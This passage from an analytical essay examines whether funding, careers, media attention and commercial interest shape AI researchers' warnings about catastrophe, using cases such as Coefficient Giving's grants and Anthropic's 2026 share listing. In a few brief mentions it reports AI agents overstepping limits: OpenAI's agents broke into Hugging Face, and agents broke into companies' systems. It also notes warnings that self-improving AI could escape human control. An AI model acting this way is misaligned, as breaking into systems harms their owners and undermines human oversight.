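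The most visible penalty in this field followed a false alarm. The IPCC's 2007 report rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as very high. The panel disowned the claim in January 2010 after heavy press criticism, and an outside body then reviewed its procedures. No such review followed the low estimate for sea level. This contrast supports the complaint, but imperfectly, because the glacier date came from a source that no scientific journal had reviewed, so the critics were punishing carelessness as well as error. The panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, resisted calls to resign and stayed for another five years.

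### False alarms about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages. By August two young computer scientists had published their own copy of the largest model. OpenAI released the original in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 itself, although the feared harm fell far short of catastrophe. Researchers mocked the company and accused it of seeking publicity, and critics still bring the episode up. It is hard to find any other harm to the company or the people involved. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, and Jack Clark, the policy director who had explained the decision to the press, later co-founded Anthropic.

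The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 that asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No lab stopped, and no catastrophe followed. The letter gave no date or probability for a catastrophe, so the lack of one does not make it a false alarm. Bengio's standing with governments rose, if anything, and later in 2023 the British government chose him to chair an international scientific report on AI safety.

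In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, and his critics often quote the remark, but he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Although his error concerned the pace of progress rather than its dangers, it shows that people can remember a mistake for years without the expert losing much.

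### False reassurances about AI

Reassuring claims about AI are easiest to check when they concern what language models could do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said a model trained only on text would therefore never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, models trained mainly on text were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that a correct answer does not prove understanding, but he had chosen the example to show a limit that users would notice. He kept his post at Meta until late 2025, when he left to found his own company. His opponents replay the clip, much as Hinton's opponents quote his line about radiologists.

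Caplan, who had defended experts against Tetlock's criticism, is a rare case of an expert who agreed in advance what he would lose if he was wrong. In January 2023 he bet $500 that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his economics exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 earned an A on one of them.

Groups of forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent by June 2022, but the best model reached 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked the early results in 2025. Its superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the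 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts 8.6 percent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute reported the forecasts as group figures, so the public could not blame any one person for them.

These cases show that experts can wrongly reassure people about AI capabilities and face few consequences. But someone who underestimates how well AI will score on a mathematics test may still be right that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Nobody could yet have been proved wrong about whether it will.

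### What the AI cases can support

None of the experts in these AI cases is documented to have lost a post or funding, whether they expected too much or too little. The cases therefore don't support the claim that false alarms bring AI researchers heavier penalties than false reassurances do. They are more consistent with penalties near zero for both errors, in which case researchers would respond mainly to how employers, colleagues and journalists react when they speak.

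The cases are few, however, and involve famous people and a well-funded company. Among stock analysts, being wrong hurt the careers of the young. A doctoral student who missed a job because of a mistaken warning or reassurance would leave no public trace. The belief that fear of a false alarm keeps AI researchers quiet therefore rests mostly on evidence from other fields, where the penalties depended on who employed the expert and what that employer was selling. A direct test would collect dated forecasts of capabilities and smaller harms from several hundred AI researchers, including junior ones, and compare the later careers of those who overestimated with those who underestimated, as Hong and Kubik did for stock analysts.

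## Who pays for research on AI risk, and what the money rewards

AI researchers are paid long before anyone can check a forecast of catastrophe, so their funders may influence what they study and say. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk fund much of the nonprofit research on it. Technology companies hire most new AI PhDs and give money to university departments.

### Risk-focused donors

The biggest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

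Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, using a slightly different set of Coefficient's grants.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
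| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

(Many entries are best guesses, and money that one funder passes to another may appear twice.)

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026. Its share of all AI safety spending is lower, because the table leaves out governments and the labs' own safety teams.

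Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research, but it also publishes calls for proposals. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited expressions of interest in work that would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A grantmaker investigates each proposal, and usually only one colleague has to approve it. When the money runs out, the grantee has to persuade Coefficient again. Its renewal for the research group Epoch AI was $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years.

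This process can select for worried researchers at several points. People who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to apply. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for founders of new organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Donors also pay for training programmes such as MATS, which admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The letter also reports that more than 80 percent of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, some at the biggest companies and in government institutes. Donors therefore have some influence over who later counts as an expert on AI risk.

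An applicant does not need a high p(doom), however. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving described human extinction or permanent disempowerment as plausible, and acknowledged that the nature and extent of the risks are still under debate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the original reasoning as a low probability of a very big outcome. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent can apply without misrepresenting their views, which would be harder for someone who puts it at one in a million. So the grants probably reward taking the subject seriously more than giving any particular probability.

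At least one sceptic has nevertheless feared losing funding for speaking out. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on the AI debate in Washington, quotes a researcher who complained that policymakers had skipped the question of whether there is a risk at all, and who spoke anonymously to protect their funding. The remark doesn't establish that a funder ever punished anyone for speaking out. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and kept funding the institute afterwards, even though the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at only 0.38 percent.

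Donors may even discourage alarm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. The company that runs its grant rounds does not want to recommend funding work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the researcher's public statements. The fund's applicants now know that they can lose a grant over what they say in public.

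### The charge that safety researchers need the threat

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has documented hundreds of groups that promote strictly regulating or halting advanced AI. According to Fortune (2025), she argues that a few donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to support his claim that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade of spending to urge elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which also produced candidates for jobs in labs, universities and government.

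These sums show that the donors have influence, but they are weak evidence that anyone is insincere. Safety nonprofits have a reason to keep attention on the danger they work on, but so do cancer charities. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, also believed in the danger before there was much of a field to protect. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, which criticizes the decision, says Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016.

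Some critics object to the spending itself. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of that year's debate over AI, cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that half a billion dollars for AI existential safety could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria. This objection does not depend on whether grantees are sincere.

Donor money also cannot explain worry among people who never received any. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. By Manifund's count, Coefficient made 232 grants in 2025, too few to have paid for most of that field, although its grantees may have influenced researchers it never funded.

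Safety researchers often reply that they could earn more by building AI. For engineers, this is probably true. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's grant rounds, advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year in November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salary. At those figures, an engineer who could get either job would earn several times as much at OpenAI. The OpenAI average covers all staff, though, and a few very large awards may raise it well above what a typical engineer receives.

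The reply is weaker for other people in the field. A policy analyst or fundraiser at a safety nonprofit may have no lab offer to turn down. The same fund's product manager job paid $100,000 to $150,000, which is not obviously a sacrifice for every potential applicant. Many safety researchers work inside frontier labs and haven't given up lab pay. The pay gap may also narrow, because Coefficient now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent.

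A researcher's decision to give up higher pay is better evidence of why she entered the field than of what shaped her views later. After ten years, her friends, her reputation and her next grant may all depend on her work on AI risk, and she would have more to lose by changing her mind than she did at the start.

### Industry money

Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Company shares can influence what these employees believe, and contracts and unvested shares may also limit what they say. University researchers need computing power from the companies and permission to study their models. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

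To find out how many academics have taken company money, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the public websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. They then widened the search to company funding for a PhD or postdoctoral post, and to any past job, internship or consultancy. They looked separately at professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

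| | Direct grant or award | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All professors with known funding | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

People often quote the 97 percent figure without mentioning the missing data. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine whether 118 of the 267 professors had received direct funding. The share of all 267 with direct funding would be 29 percent if none of those 118 had received any, and 73 percent if all had. The method also tends to push the shares up, because one line on a website is enough to count a professor as having a tie, while counting her as having none requires a fairly complete CV. In the ethics group, only one professor was counted as having no tie of any kind, and 16 were unknown.

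The ethics group was no more dependent on companies than professors who work on AI in general. Of the 83 general AI professors with known funding, 48 had received a direct grant, again 58 percent. The figures are therefore no evidence that companies singled out ethicists, but they do show that company money was common at these four universities, which are among the richest in the field and may not be typical. The count ends in April 2020, before the boom in language models, and it covers ethics and fairness rather than catastrophic risk.

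Abdalla and Abdalla compare these companies with the tobacco industry, which in 1954 responded to evidence about lung cancer by setting up a research council. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but lawyers usually chose the projects, and they would not fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They preferred basic cancer biology, or studies that attributed cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. An industry can therefore slant a body of research by choosing which questions to fund, without asking any scientist to write something false.

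Litigation exposed the tobacco industry's internal documents, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they have nothing similar for technology companies. They think contact with a funder's views can shift a researcher's own without anyone intending it, and they do not claim that the companies set out to influence academics. They did not measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

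Company money doesn't always favour reassurance either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. The nonprofit FAR.AI received money in 2025 from both Coefficient and a safety fund that the labs' industry body supports, as it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) treats OpenAI's grants for research on superhuman AI and Open Philanthropy's grants as parts of the same problem, in which predictions about superintelligence make every other concern look small. If that criticism is right, a company might gladly pay for work on a future catastrophe but avoid paying for work on the harm its products do now.

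### Donors whose wealth comes from the labs

Industry money and donor money are becoming harder to tell apart. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which is mostly Anthropic shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, giving away a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion. This is 20 times what Manifund's funders together expect to give to AI safety in 2026, but the projection depends on both companies' share listings and covers every cause, including medicine and poverty.

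Several established donors also have ties to the labs. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (who funds Schmidt Sciences), and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). Salon (2024) criticizes this overlap, arguing that the people most frightened of AI helped start and finance the race they warn about.

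Donors like these have no obvious reason to play down AI risk in general. Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares can pay for research on misaligned AI, or for criticism of OpenAI, without hurting the value of the shares. But he would lose money if a government halted frontier development, or if an investigator found that Anthropic had been negligent. His grantees might therefore warn loudly about AI but go easy on Anthropic or avoid calling for a shutdown, even if nobody asked them to. Tallinn's example is some evidence against this, since the policies he wants to fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches.

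The issue became practical after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI brought in two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, and the main donor behind Redwood was an early investor in OpenAI's chief rival. This is a conflict of interest on paper, but it is not evidence that the findings were affected. TNW is more concerned that the people who examine the labs may in future depend on money from lab shares. If those shares crashed, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just as the case for it grew stronger.

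Some funders have tried to limit conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would, by default, donate all their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes one conflict but doesn't address shares that future donors own. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

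### What proof of funding bias looks like in medicine

Medical researchers have studied funding bias for decades by comparing the conclusions of studies with different sponsors. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

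The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But a company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial, for instance by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed, which would create some of the difference even if money changed nobody's judgement. That preference would less easily explain why, in sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed less often with the study's own results (a ratio of 0.83). This mismatch suggests that some authors described their findings too generously.

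The effect persists in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

Neither Weiss-Blatt nor Abdalla and Abdalla provides evidence of this kind about AI risk. They traced who received money, which would be only the first step for a medical reviewer. The next would be to collect many papers on one question, have readers who don't know the funder rate each conclusion, and compare the ratings by funding source. That would be difficult for p(doom), since few research groups estimate the same risk in the same way. An unfunded comparison group would also be hard to assemble, because one donor dominates the nonprofits and companies fund so many of the professors.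 Narrower questions would be easier. For example, a reviewer could use published safety assessments of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to check whether groups with Anthropic-linked donors judge Anthropic more leniently than other groups do.

### Choosing believers or changing beliefs

Even a clear difference in views between funded and unfunded researchers would not show what caused it. Suppose researchers with grants from a risk-focused donor put p(doom) at 20 percent on average, while other researchers put it at 5 percent. If the grantees already believed 20 percent when they applied, the difference comes from whom the donor chose to fund. If they believed 5 percent then and 20 percent three years later, either the money or three years of studying the subject may have changed their minds.

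Grant winners are better compared with applicants who narrowly missed a grant than with the field at large, because the two groups are alike in most respects. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 applicants were endorsed but not funded. A researcher could ask the winners and these 58 for their p(doom) every year. If the two groups gave similar answers at first and the winners then became more worried than the 58, the likely cause would be the grants or the work they paid for. If after several years the two groups were equally worried, but both were far more worried than the field, that would suggest that worried people were more likely to apply or that reviewers favored them.

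Those grants averaged about $30,000, perhaps too little to change anyone's outlook. Coefficient could run the same test with grants that are often many times larger, since it knows whom it turned down. Technology companies could also run it on professors who applied for their research awards, and the prediction would be that the winners become less worried.

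## Attention, and the claim that AI companies profit from alarm

A researcher who warns of catastrophe can gain readers, interviews and book sales as well as grants. Critics also say these warnings bring AI companies customers and investors. The two claims need separate evidence, because a warning that makes a researcher famous can still lose their employer money.

### What audiences reward

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios, and PBS later interviewed him. One popular post is poor evidence that alarm draws more attention than calm, since many frightening posts about AI go almost unread.

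Better measurements come from outside AI. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 headlines from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on its readers. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, enough to turn 1,000 clicks into about 1,023. Sad words raised the rate, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it. The study therefore suggests that readers slightly prefer bad news, though that preference may not extend to frightening news.

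The press has not always favoured alarm about AI. Researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined 760 British news articles from 2018 and found that nearly 60 percent centred on companies' products and announcements. About a third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as in universities. The balance may have changed since chatbots brought the risk of human extinction into ordinary news coverage years later.

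Journalists can make a speaker sound more alarmed by shortening what he said. Axios' article on the uproar gives Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk but omits his remark that the risk from current models is low.

Striking optimism sells too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but so did Ray Kurzweil the year before with *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in which he looks forward to people merging with AI. Invitations to speak may depend more on conflict than on either view. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander joked that podcasters and debating societies had flooded him with offers to host a debate after he publicly challenged Pinker to one. The hosts needed Pinker, who argues that AI may not be so dangerous, as much as they needed Alexander.

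People with moderate views complain that this debate crowds them out. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, argues that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" have overshadowed careful analysis of how AI could do harm. Moderates do get some recognition. Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI included Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can usefully estimate extinction risk, as well as Yudkowsky.

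None of this shows that researchers exaggerate their views, because an editor who wants an alarming quotation can get one from a researcher who is sincerely alarmed.

### Danger as an advertisement

In September 2026 some observers accused Anthropic of frightening people to help its planned share listing. Alexander separates the accusation into three versions: companies want to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to bring in rules that shut out competitors. For each version, a critic has to show both that warnings benefit the company and that the company gives them for that reason.

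Serazio and Seymour both make the advertising argument. According to this argument, people who hear that a product might kill everyone will conclude that it must be very capable, and businesses pay more for capable software, so the warning attracts buyers. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that these extra sales are worth more than whatever the company loses by scaring other customers, voters and regulators.

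An article in Fortune (2026) says that Amodei's warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors. But it compares AI companies with airlines, which learned to stop telling passengers that flying was "safe" because the word made them think of crashes. Similarly, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* says that the founders who signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 now seem baffled that the public believed them. Both are opinion pieces without sales figures.

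If warning about danger helped sell AI, competitors would have a reason to do it too, and most have not. The chief executives of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have generally played down the risk of extinction while selling AI or the chips that run it. LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Perhaps warnings help only a company that customers already see as careful, but critics usually make a broader argument.

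### Extinction as a distraction

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent research group AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected the harm its products can do now, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have also used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware.

Khlaaf's criticism could be right even if Anthropic had no wish to distract anyone. The distraction argument goes further by assuming that the public and legislators have limited attention, so worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms. It also assumes that rules on present harms would cost the company more than rules on catastrophe, and that the company talks about extinction to avoid rules on present harms.

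Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern throughout. Reading a few headlines in a survey is a weak substitute for months of news coverage, and a legislature can take on fewer additional topics than a voter can. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the claim.

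Anthropic's statements also fit poorly with the claim that AI companies use alarm to keep attention off their present effects. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI will destroy jobs, a harm that is both near-term and unpopular. A company with that aim would probably not have mentioned job losses.

### Rules that favour large firms

Alexander thinks the most popular of the three stories is regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Its first premise is that large firms can afford safety tests and lawyers more easily than small ones. The critic then has to show that the particular rules a company asks for would hurt its rivals more than itself, and that the company spreads fear to get them passed.

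The best evidence for a commercial interest concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign a letter supporting a permissive policy toward them. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* suggests that the company wants control of the technology. Amodei says he does not want to ban such models as a category, but he is lobbying for mandatory safety testing and for limits on using one company's model to train another's. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, Anthropic has warned that cheaper open-weight models could push down prices. So Anthropic would gain from restrictions on these models, whatever it believes about safety. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the letter, so large labs do not share a strategy here.

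Another test is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that spared small developers by applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Large companies that wanted strict rules to keep out small rivals should have supported the bill more strongly, although some opponents thought it would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models.

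In September 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the bill would override significant parts of state law without clearly replacing them with anything better. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz doesn't think the draft came close to one. If he is right, Anthropic was trying to limit its own obligations, as companies in most industries do, which is self-serving but doesn't require frightening the public.

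Critics can also fit a selfish motive to almost anything Anthropic does. Amodei has answered them by listing costly decisions, including delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and fighting the US Department of Defense over restrictions on military use. He acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A critic who treats support for a law as regulatory capture and opposition to it as greed learns nothing about the company's motives from either position. The charge becomes testable only if the critic says beforehand what a sincere company would do differently.

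(Reason magazine makes a claim that doesn't depend on motive at all. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands. Sincere people could cause that as easily as schemers.)

### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all three stories clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

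For the first point he relies mainly on the 2024 survey of conference researchers, and on Hinton and Bengio. Hinton is an awkward example of an unaffiliated expert because he worked at Google until 2023, though he left to speak about the danger. The survey refutes the idea that only people with something to sell are worried, though it cannot establish that academics are exactly as worried as company staff. Bengio and Hinton also know the technology well enough to judge it for themselves, which is a reply to the objection that academics picked up the fear from the companies' publicity.

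The second point is better documented than most claims about motives. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate so they would not neglect safety in a race.

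But early sincerity doesn't rule out using warnings strategically later. A person can believe a warning and still choose when to give it, and to whom, for commercial advantage. Someone who suspects Amodei of this would need evidence that Anthropic's warnings follow its commercial calendar, or that it describes the same danger differently to different audiences.

There is a little evidence about how Anthropic addresses different audiences. The company warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that its share registration also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accuses the company of boasting to investors about what it warns the public against. Both statements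 can be sincere, since a technique can be profitable and dangerous. But Anthropic plainly adapts its emphasis to its audience, and the 2013 discussion does not show how much.

The timing is harder to interpret, because the warnings grew louder as the listing approached but also as the models became more capable and AI agents broke into real companies' systems. David Krueger, in his testimony on openparliament.ca, explained the chief executives' warnings differently. He thinks they are desperate for someone to step in and defuse a race that they fear and do not expect to stop.

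### What the warnings did to the listing

Alexander's third argument, that a plot would be dumb, depends on how warnings affect a company. Some of the consequences in September were clearly unwelcome. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's post might be complicating the listing.

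The shares had no public price then, so nobody could watch investors react on the day. The later figures are these.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's listing |
|---|---|
| September, week of the uproar | Possible value of $2 trillion |
| Early October | Still $2 trillion |
| 10 November | Price range set at $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | Priced at $83, or about $1.5 trillion including staff options and similar claims |
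| 19 November | Opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97 |
| 24 November | Fell below $83 in early trading |

Investors' alarm at the warnings may not explain most of the drop from $2 trillion, which came later. People were still discussing that figure about a month after the warnings, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions worries about debt and data-centre spending, and a scandal at Nvidia. The Straits Times connects the fall below the offer price with a wider sell-off in technology shares, and quotes a fund manager who thought the shares had probably been overpriced to begin with.

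Investors were still keen, and Anthropic priced the shares above its own range, increased the number on sale from 825 million to about 980 million, and raised a record $81.3 billion. This doesn't prove the advertising argument, because investors may have bought for the revenue. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that nobody can pay to escape extinction. Avoiding the shares wouldn't make an investor who believes in extinction any safer, so he may as well ignore that risk when valuing them. A warning that made a government likely to halt AI development would matter much more to him.

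There was no visible loss of customers. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter. But only about three weeks of the third quarter came after the September warnings, and companies with existing contracts may take months to switch.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the warnings helped or hurt Anthropic commercially. Now that its shares trade every day, a researcher could measure how they move relative to other AI shares after each new warning from the company's staff. If warnings of danger persuade investors that the technology is powerful, Anthropic's shares should tend to rise.

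### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories to the MisAnthropic Statement. The center complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate, and that it lobbied to weaken state safety bills.

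*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Pinker also signed, so the list can't be used to count the people who fear extinction. But those who do fear it have little reason to protect a company's sales pitch, and some of them had attacked Anthropic before. In *Anthropic delenda est*, the campaigner Holly Elmore accuses the company of "safety washing", by which she means persuading people that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies who helped make it.

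Their accusation differs from the claim that warnings about AI's dangers advertise its power. They say Anthropic markets itself as a careful supplier, and that fear helps it only because frightened people will look for one. Anthropic could then exaggerate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of its own models, so anyone checking its statements for bias would have to examine those two kinds of claim separately.

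The statement's organisers also wanted attention. They gave it a punning name and released it when many business reporters were writing about Anthropic. Those choices are no more evidence of insincerity than Coxon's September timing was.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the promise at length. He gave up little by making it that day. If Anthropic one day holds back a profitable model while a rival releases one, that will be better evidence that he meant it.

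### The company's interest and the researcher's

Even if Anthropic profited from the September warnings, that wouldn't show why Hubinger wrote his. Axios reported that some people saw his post as a communications blunder. If they were right, he was speaking against his employer's interest. A warning can also hurt a company while winning its author admirers among people worried about AI.

Newport, who has no reason to flatter people who expect superintelligence, grants that OpenAI's interest in going public may have added pressure to do well on a benchmark. But the more he talks to people connected with the labs, the more he attributes the labs' irresponsible behaviour to a commitment to futurist ideas.

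Critics often point to employees' shares as a motive for alarm. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, so many of them had a stake in the opening price. Nobody has yet shown whether warnings raise or lower the price, so it is unclear whether that stake gave them a reason to sound frightened or to keep quiet.

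## The doomer label in academic machine learning

A researcher whose warning about AI attracts readers may lose the respect of colleagues who think the subject is silly and fear she has become a "doomer". The term first described people who thought oil shortages would bring down civilisation, and by 2023 it was common for people who expect a catastrophe from AI.

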